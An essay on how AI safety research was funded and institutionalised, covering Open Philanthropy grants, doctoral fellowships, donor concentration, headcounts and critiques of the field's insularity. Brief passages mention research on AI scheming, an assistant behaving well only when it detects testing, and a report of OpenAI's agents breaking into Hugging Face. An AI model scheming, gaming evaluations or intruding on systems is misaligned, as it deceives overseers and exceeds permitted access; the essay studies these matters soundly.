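He looked most closely at bioethics. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that most doctors saw as a distraction from treating patients. Philosophers and theologians took up these questions full-time, so they were the available experts when government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s.

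Private donors paid for much of this. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops and published what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute that was founded in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser estimated that $10 million to $20 million, spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s, probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics.

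The change is clearest in teaching. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984. Because no school had required the course, publishers had produced no textbooks for it, so instructors turned to *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by early members of the Kennedy Institute.

The donors were also lucky that the American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience for most of the century, so nobody was competing with bioethicists for authority over it. In Europe, medical societies kept their authority and bioethicists had much less influence, although the new technologies were the same. Muehlhauser thought American bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its donors, but he said it was hard to know. AI safety in 2017 also had little competition, since most AI researchers had left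 the subject alone, but few courts or governments were asking for advice from AI safety researchers yet.

Two other fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, had stayed small for decades. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine can't save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. Advocates of both sought publicity before they had much technical work to show, and they dismissed the cryobiologists and chemists whose work was closest to theirs. The media attention irritated those scientists, some of whom wrongly suspected that it had brought in large sums of money.

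According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists then changed their societies' bylaws to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Similarly, the US government's nanotechnology programme largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether the quarrels had made any difference. The account of the cryobiologists' behaviour comes from one of the parties, and both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims are doubtful. Still, AI safety resembled them uncomfortably, since MIRI had spent its first decade mostly on advocacy and *Superintelligence* was famous before there were many technical papers. There was good reason to recruit some machine learning researchers, because they were the scientists best placed to shut AI safety out.

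Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, offered a model for doing so. From the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes at leading American law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and Olin funded new programmes at eight more between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field between 1985 and 1989. A fellowship for economics students who wanted law degrees had 33 fellows, 16 of whom went on to academic posts.

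Muehlhauser concluded that donors had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and open calls for research, and that these methods "often work". His sample probably makes them look more effective than they are, because people write more histories of fields that succeeded. He also warned that twentieth-century free-market economists had an advantage others might lack, since their ideas suited rich businesses that could afford to promote them. Open Philanthropy was already using several of these methods, so his study served more to check its strategy than to create it.

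### Grants to established professors

In 2017 Open Philanthropy made three four-year grants to groups that were already eminent in machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists the aims as building a pipeline of younger researchers, making progress on technical problems and further establishing safety as a field. Liang would spend about a fifth of his research time on the project, with about three graduate students. Its *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes a similar arrangement for Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, who would each give a fifth of their time and work with four students on robots that misbehave because of badly specified objectives.

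The largest of the three grants went to Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal. Many of the most talented people in machine learning spent time in his laboratory before moving to other universities and companies, according to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). Deep learning had been nearly absent from the 2015 competition, and this grant funded safety research at one of the main centres of deep learning.

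More grants of the same kind followed. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* records one for students working on robustness and on making a system's decisions easier to interpret. Its *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records another for Jacob Steinhardt, and its *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records a renewal for Liang.

| Date | Recipients | Amount | Length |
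|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | 4 years |
| July 2017 | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, Mila | $2,400,000 | 4 years |
| October 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | 4 years |
| November 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | $1,145,000 | 3 years |
| December 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1,111,000 | 3 years |
| November 2021 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,500,000 | 3 years |

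Liang had roughly $334,000 a year for four years, enough to take on students and expect to fund them for most of a doctorate. Grants from the 2015 competition, by contrast, came in small and uncertain yearly instalments.

Money no longer limited safety research at Mila. Bengio told Open Philanthropy that he could productively use another $400,000 a year for this work, and it gave him the full amount. Two co-investigators at McGill University, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, said they could use $200,000 a year between them, and Open Philanthropy funded that too. A bigger grant would have achieved little unless more of the laboratory's members wanted to work on safety.

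Open Philanthropy let the professors change topics because it thought the subject was too new for a fixed plan. Some of its technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's proposals, but he was free to choose his directions for four years. He still had a reason to consider the funder's opinions, because Open Philanthropy wrote that it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising. The professors could influence Open Philanthropy too. Its programme officer, Daniel Dewey, had doubted one line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was likely to be useful.

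Open Philanthropy kept funding several of these groups. It later gave Mila another $2 million over two years, and its *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records $775,000 for Dragan's group in February 2025. The renewals show that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but that is only modest evidence of success because it had picked the professors itself. Steinhardt's career is more informative about the pipeline from student to professor. He was a doctoral student in early 2015, and by the end of 2019 he was a Berkeley professor with money for his own students. But he had been advising Open Philanthropy for years, so he was hardly a newcomer drawn in by its grants.

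Open Philanthropy also supported machine learning security, a related field already familiar to computer scientists. It gave $100,000 for research at Stanford led by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr. Security researchers look for the worst a trained system can do, which is close to what safety researchers want to know.

Open Philanthropy's university grants were small compared with some of its other spending. The three awards it made in 2017 totaled about $5.2 million over four years. In March of that year, it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory.

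### Doctoral fellowships

In 2018 Open Philanthropy started funding doctoral students directly. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) describes up to five years of support, with a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees. Because these students cost a supervisor little or nothing, they can more easily work on safety in a group whose professor has no funding for it and perhaps little interest in it.

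According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, it looked for fellows with academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning. It also wanted people who planned to make the long-term effects of AI central to their research. The table's information on the last class comes from Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*.

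| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 or 5 | 397 | $1.0 million or $1.3 million |
| 2022 | 11 | No figure | $1,840,000 |

For the 2021 class, Open Philanthropy lists four fellows and about $1 million, while Good Ventures lists five and about $1.3 million. The difference is roughly the cost of one fellowship, so one person may have declined the award or given it up. Over five years the programme supported 40 or 41 students for about $9 million, almost exactly the total of the six grants to professors.

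In 2021 the fellowship accepted only about one applicant in a hundred. Open Philanthropy spent nearly $82 million on technical safety that year, so a shortage of money can't explain the low acceptance rate. It evidently saw few candidates who met its standard. Nearly all students that good would have finished a doctorate without its help. The fellowship may have changed their thesis topics, but finding out would require tracking both the fellows and the strong applicants who were rejected.

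### From laboratories to training programmes

Open Philanthropy's spending rose steeply after 2015, though not every year. The available figures cover somewhat different things, so they are a better guide to the scale of the spending than to its exact growth.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | Technical safety; in effect, its share of the 2015 competition |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Technical safety |
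| 2017 | $43.2 million | Technical safety, including $30 million for OpenAI |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Technical safety |
| 2023 | About $46 million | AI safety |
| 2024 | $28 million | Technical safety |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2026 | $1 billion planned | All catastrophic risks |

The 2023 figure comes from Longterm Wiki, which took it from a funding overview on LessWrong. The last two figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of donors by a platform that handles small grants. The planned $1 billion also has to cover dangers such as engineered pandemics.

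Coefficient now focuses less on professors. Its team for "capacity-building", its name for drawing people into work on catastrophic risks, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team's largest grants go to training programmes, shared offices, conferences, student groups and career advice. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, got $25.6 million over three years, while the fellowships and the six grants to professors had totalled about $18 million.

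In September 2026 Coefficient Giving also appealed for people to found new safety organisations, through *Project Tailwind*. According to Manifund, the project will pay $2 million to $20 million at the "seed" stage alone, so one young organisation could receive more than Bengio, Liang, Levine and Dragan did together in 2017. Coefficient still funds academics, and recently committed $10 million to an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

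### Dependence on one donor

Manifund's survey gives the best available picture of who pays for AI safety. The shares below are calculated from its estimates for thirteen funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1,000 million | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
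| Ten others | $97 million | 17% | $402 million | 22% |

These numbers are rough. Coefficient's 2025 total includes $85 million from a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks, but its public database omits some large AI grants. If Coefficient's own figure of $351 million committed is more accurate, its share was 69%. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the survey excludes government funding and AI companies' spending on their own research.

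Funding in 2026 is less spread out among donors than it appears. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million recommended in this year's main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn long financed alone.

As a single rich and patient donor, Open Philanthropy could promise four years of support, let professors change direction, and start Russell's centre without waiting for a public agency to decide. But it couldn't make a university spend the money, and a grant at Oxford went unspent.

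This dependence also gives one organisation's opinions great weight in which topics researchers study. According to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, which relays an analysis on LessWrong, 68% of the $28 million in technical grants for 2024 (about $19 million) went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Liang's grants show how the topics changed in one laboratory. In 2017 he proposed to study robustness, verification and systems that know what they don't know. Later, after an open call for benchmarks of that general kind, Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $2,937,000 for a project he led to measure how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks.

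Liang chose to apply, and governments and companies do need benchmarks. But a researcher who thought benchmarks were a distraction had few other places to ask for a similar sum. If there were several large donors, one donor's misjudgement would matter less.

Some of the newer money raises a different worry about independence, because the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose systems safety researchers need to criticise. By November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June. Coefficient also invests in some AI companies, but has tried to avoid this conflict by giving the shares away. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that they will go to that charity. Coefficient therefore won't gain directly if a company prospers, though it has supported the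 charity for 15 years and might need to give it less.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list on the stock market. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, objects that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. She gives the example of Redwood Research, a Coefficient-funded nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

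Anthropic went public in November 2026. The month before, Manifund's founder had asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that one person who answered would have guessed more than 10%. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to such a fall. Another reply was that safety funding would matter less in that world, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly, but a student two years into a five-year doctorate would still need funding.

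### Public money

Governments began to fund safety research on a large scale in 2023. The US National Science Foundation set up a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with help from Open Philanthropy. Unlike the 2015 competition, it offered computer scientists safety grants from an agency whose approval their departments already valued.

AI Forge, a newer joint programme of the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA, funds university-led research on interpreting, controlling and testing AI systems. According to Manifund, the call that closed in November 2026 offered awards of about $1.5 million, more than Liang's entire 2017 grant. But the awards last one year, so a professor who uses one to hire a doctoral student must soon find more money.

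The British government started what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million. The institute's Alignment Project has raised £27 million for outside researchers, only part of it public money. Contributors include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and nobody has published how much each gave.

Britain's research agency ARIA has committed about $74 million to AI safety, Canada about $36 million and Australia about $20 million. With the British institute and smaller American and European programmes, government commitments total roughly $340 million over several years. Coefficient's public database lists more than that in grants for 2025 alone. Much of the government money also supports the new institutes' own work, so not all of it is university funding. Its main value to universities may be that it doesn't come from the same few wealthy donors, though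 elections and budget decisions can affect it.

### Whether the spending worked

In 2026 a member of Coefficient's capacity-building team published a case for this kind of spending, arguing that someone who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has roughly doubled their own contribution. Whether that is realistic depends on how easily people change careers, so the team asked people about this.

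In 2023 an Open Philanthropy team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Each named the four most important influences on their career, without a list to choose from. About 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University student groups came first, named by 25%, followed by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, named by 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing was named by 11%, Bostrom's by 4% and the Future of Humanity Institute by 3%.

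This is good evidence that the programmes reached people who are now in the field. It is much weaker evidence that the programmes put them there. The number a donor needs is

additional people = people who credit a programme × share who would otherwise have done something else.

The survey helps estimate the first term but has no comparison group for estimating the second. If 60 people in 100 credit a programme, but 40 of them would have entered the field anyway, the programme added 20. The survey also omitted nearly everyone who attended a student group and then lost interest or was put off by it.

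The case is also a self-assessment, since its author helps award the grants, chose the eight people whose career stories accompany the survey, and quoted supportive colleagues and the head of an organisation that Coefficient funds. The author acknowledged that such programmes can do harm and that there was no rigorous way to compare them with direct research. Muehlhauser's study describes a harsher review, which Michael Horowitz wrote for a conservative foundation in 1980. It criticised almost everything conservative donors were funding in the law. Many donors stopped funding the activities he had faulted, and the organisations they backed instead did much better.

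Even taken at face value, the survey offers little evidence about university research. Muehlhauser had listed student groups, where people read and argue about AI, among the ways to build an advocacy movement. His methods for building an academic field were the professorships, courses and fellowships. The 2026 case was written by someone who split their time in 2021 equally between technical grants and capacity-building, and who came to believe that the capacity-building team was having several times the impact, perhaps ten times. The writer now thinks the opportunities in technical research are significantly better than they were then.

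## Where safety research settled: universities, nonprofit institutes and companies

Open Philanthropy's early grants went largely to professors and doctoral students, but its later money went increasingly to programmes outside universities. Researchers also moved towards organisations outside universities. In the most detailed headcount, from 2025, university groups had fewer than a quarter of the full-time posts in technical AI safety, and nonprofits had almost twice as many as universities. Academics still write a large share of the papers, so whether the field became academic depends partly on whether you count jobs or publications.

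### Who employs safety researchers

That headcount comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that estimates about 1,100 full-time positions worldwide, roughly 600 of them technical and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. For each organisation, the author checked the staff page, LinkedIn and recent research, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess.

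The post groups organisations by research topic, but its list also makes it possible to sort them by employer. The 604 technical posts at active organisations divide like this:

| Employer | Posts | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 254 | 42% | METR (31), Apart Research (30), MATS (20) |
| Companies | 163 | 27% | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), Goodfire (29) |
| Universities | 136 | 23% | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), David Krueger's group (15) |
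| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | Britain's AI Security Institute (50) |

Universities have an even smaller share of the non-technical posts, about 53 of the 489 listed. Nearly half of those 53 are at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which also studies many topics besides safety.

The company figures are the least reliable. The post lists only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, and readers also found its numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly low. The author had tried to count only teams that worked on safety full-time, partly by reading the companies' research agendas.

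Six months later, a newspaper columnist got a much larger number. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, thirteen times the forum post's figure. Mentat objects that nobody defined what counted as safety work. If Olson's total replaces the forum post's figures for these companies, the number of technical positions rises to about 890, with the companies' share rising to half and the universities' share falling to 15%.

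But the post also omits many academics. It lists 17 university groups but leaves out Mila in Montreal, where Open Philanthropy had funded safety research since 2017. A professor with two students working on robustness would probably not appear unless their laboratory called itself a safety group. The three leading machine learning conferences accepted more safety papers in 2025 than there are technical researchers on the list, and most such papers now come from outside the known safety organisations. The headcount is therefore a much better measure of the community that calls itself AI safety than of everyone who does the research.

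The estimates for earlier years are flawed in a different way, because the author assumed that each organisation had its present number of staff from the year it was founded. The model therefore includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in the model. Another noticed that the author's figures for past years kept rising as more organisations were found, and inferred that the present total might be too low by a third to a half.

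Universities have a larger role when measured by number of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared generative AI research from a set of universities and companies between January 2020 and March 2025, dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The universities produced the equivalent of 438 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies 255. But the subject made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers, at 20% compared with 14% for the universities.

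The move away from universities may also be mainly Western. In China, research groups are concentrated at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The forum post's technical list includes only one Chinese group, at Peking University.

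### What drew people out of universities

Ten years ago a university laboratory could afford to train a language model on a handful of GPUs, the chips used for most AI computing. By 2025 a leading model required more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Safety researchers don't usually need to train such a model, but many want to examine one, and companies keep the inner workings of their best models private. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on the strongest systems. They are only partly right, since some company employees report little more access than academics have.

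Companies also pay far more than universities. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

Universities are slow as well. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in this field is like three years elsewhere. The delay most bothers people who expect human-level AI very soon. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects it within two years might think there is no time to write papers. A doctorate, which can take six years, would seem even worse to them.

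Hiring rules also pushed people out of universities. Oxford's restrictions were one reason the Future of Humanity Institute's governance group left in 2021. Nonprofits can hire anyone they like. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists paid or free training programmes for outsiders, most of which require neither a doctorate nor previous publications in machine learning. One of them, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

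Some researchers left universities that had given them a place. Most of the Berkeley centre's former doctoral students went to companies or nonprofits. New York University's Alignment Research Group opened in 2022 and had closed by 2024. Yoshua Bengio had ample money for safety research at Mila but still set up a separate nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025.

Researchers who join companies give up some freedom to publish. From about 2022, as DeepMind and OpenAI began to sell more products, both restricted what their staff could release. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts mostly for how they would look, not for whether they were right. He said this discouraged people from starting some projects. He spoke anonymously and only about one company, but his account gives a reason to be careful with counts of company papers,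 because outsiders don't know what is missing from them. Nonprofits have neither a university's bureaucracy nor a product to protect, but most depend on a few donors.

### What universities offer now

Still, students can study AI safety at a university far more easily than they could in 2014. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that academia has no shortage of students. Sixteen of the 17 university groups in the 2025 headcount started in 2016 or later. A typical group has about eight people, enough for a doctoral student to have a supervisor and some colleagues who can read a draft.

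These groups now extend beyond a few centres with a rich donor. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author of *The Off-Switch Game*, leads an alignment group at MIT, and there are others at Wisconsin and George Washington University. The group at Harvard is a student team. Students elsewhere have formed campus groups and asked their departments for courses on alignment. Cambridge has a master's course on global risk.

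Supervisors are harder to find than students. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, suggests that the main shortage may be of experienced researchers who can mentor others. Departures to companies worsen this shortage, because a graduate who becomes a professor can train perhaps a dozen researchers, while one who joins a company usually trains fewer. Nonprofits supply some of what universities lack. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* describes computing infrastructure, workshops, fellowships and teaching materials for researchers at other institutions.

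### The "epistemic culture" study

By 2022, researchers were studying this mixture of forums, nonprofits and training programmes. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton (Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang) examined its "epistemic culture", the habits by which a group produces claims and decides which to believe. Their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

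They wanted to know who does AI safety work, and started with the recipients of the FTX Future Fund, the charity that Sam Bankman-Fried paid for before his fraud came to light. In an interview for Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed said that most of the people they found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Many had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. A summary of the research by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, names four channels through which the community grows and produces knowledge:

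- **Online communities:** web forums and career advice. People post research on the forums without peer review, and others build on it very quickly.
- **Forecasting:** predictions about the future of AI.
- **Research papers:** technical work on making AI safe.
- **Prize competitions:** contests that pay for answers to questions the organisers choose.

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the community's efforts to recruit people and to produce knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might read a worrying forecast on a forum, get career advice from a charity in the same network and win a prize competition run by the network's members. The student might then post the result on the forum and take a job at an organisation with the same funder. Everyone who judged the student's work would already agree about what the problem is, so if they were all wrong about it, probably nobody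 involved would notice.

The network's money also reached people outside it. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the Future Fund had sometimes funded computer science professors to do research instead of teaching for a semester. She said the professors treated this as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about the "ideological project" behind it. Ahmed thinks the community's claims remain speculative but have gained great influence over governments and the press.

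The study starts with Bankman-Fried's grantees. He was a prominent effective altruist, so anyone who starts there will find a close network with similar ideas. That is a reasonable way to study the network, but it can't show how much safety research happens outside it. The conference papers suggest that a great deal has been done elsewhere, at least since 2023. People who share a reading list can still reach correct conclusions, so to show that insularity has damaged the research, critics need examples of mistakes that outsiders would have caught.

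### Signs of damage

Transformer's article gives some possible examples. Its criticism comes from fairly close to the network, since Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Specialists in language processing complained that the newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and so kept rediscovering existing methods. A reviewer from the right speciality might have prevented this. In 2024 Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that academics were joining in anyway, since students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

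Another criticism concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A group of researchers compared the evidence for scheming with work from about fifty years ago on teaching language to apes. Scientists in that field hoped for a positive result and read too much into what the animals did. Most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already believed that very powerful AI might arrive soon. The critics wanted stricter standards of evidence because they took the risk seriously. Their comparison shows how the research could go wrong, but doesn't establish that the main results are mistaken.

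Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for signs of outside checking in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing outside checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone, had no comparison group, and describes independent verification as limited in mainstream AI too. The study is decent evidence that alignment research gets little outside checking, but it doesn't show that a closed community is the reason.

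Some of the isolation is a choice. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and they were too busy. Many of them publish instead on the AI Alignment Forum, which admits people who have earned the trust of existing members. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify for membership.

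### Whether universities would do better

*The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that the community should accept the drawbacks of universities and make safety a respected academic field. It concedes that academia is bureaucratic, slow and obsessed with credentials, but argues that writing for peer review forces people to give concrete solutions to concrete problems, and that the public relies on academia to tell "knowledge from quackery".

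The replies to the essay are mostly sceptical. One reader thought academia might solve alignment in a hundred years, but that the world needed an answer in ten, and argued that the pressure to publish steers academics towards small problems in current systems that they can finish quickly. Another warned that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety would let its professors carry on as before and add the word "safety" to their press releases. That reader preferred to fund particular projects, whether at a university, a company or a nonprofit, and the essay's author agreed.

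The sceptics also pointed out that Chris Olah and his colleagues had made much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability at OpenAI and Anthropic. The author answered that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's decisions. Both examples are correct, which suggests that neither companies nor universities have a general advantage.

Peer review in machine learning also works poorly. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that the ICML conference extended its ethics policy to condemn the practice. By the time a conference publishes an important paper, most specialists have already read it online.

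The critics of AI safety also had difficulty with peer review. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the issue of *First Monday* containing the study by Ahmed and her colleagues, told Hendrix that computing conferences had resisted papers about power in the AI industry, which reviewers found too negative about the community. The editors therefore arranged a "supportive" process in which the contributors reviewed one another's work. Like the safety researchers, the critics had responded by setting up a friendlier venue. Their complaint about the conferences may well be justified, and if it is, established reviewers can shut out unwelcome ideas just as a small network can.

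The need for access is a stronger argument for doing safety research at companies. Outsiders can't study a model before its release, or watch how its behaviour changes in training, unless the company lets them. Someone has to do that work, and for now most of the people doing it must be company employees or outsiders the company invites.

Few people check results after publication, and neither speed nor access explains why. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's mathematics showed that outside scrutiny doesn't have to wait for a journal. A donor that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year could afford to commission such reviews regularly.

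### What counts as AI safety

All these counts and complaints depend on a shared definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a very broad one, under which a project belongs to the field if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They expect most safety researchers to accept this definition when asked. In practice, though, these researchers often treat work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy as marginal or a different subject.

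Harding and Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, blame the habit of describing the field's purpose as preventing catastrophes from future systems, and the growing habit of presenting it as a branch of safety engineering. They use "conceptual engineering", which means working out what meaning of a word would be most useful rather than how people use it now. They argue that the answer has practical effects because a field's borders influence what its members read, whom they work with, and which experts a government invites to a meeting.

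They also point out that harms that seem unrelated can require the same research. Suppose two programs for screening job applicants give the same answers in every test, but one relies on the applicants' race. Or suppose two AI assistants behave equally well, but one does so only because it detects that it is being tested. In both cases the outputs look fine, so an investigator has to examine the computation inside. A method for finding discrimination might also help find deception, and vice versa.

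Safety and ethics researchers still rarely work together. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) mostly thought the two groups had compatible goals but lacked contacts in each other's fields. They appreciated meetings such as the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but thought these still leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

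Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different groups to cooperate around while each understands it differently. For example, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination as a safety problem. SB 1047, a Californian bill from 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could pass either standard and fail the other.

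The broad definition also has weaknesses. It classifies research by its aim, and researchers can easily claim an aim they don't have. Open Philanthropy suspected some applicants to the 2015 grants competition of doing this. The definition also gives little help in setting priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it near zero will disagree about the merits of almost everything. Working in the same field would not settle that disagreement, but it would make each side more likely to read the other's evidence.

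The definition of safety research also affects how much of it appears to happen in universities. A headcount using Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would include everyone who studies algorithmic fairness, leaked personal data or automated propaganda, and universities would probably employ a much larger share of the total.
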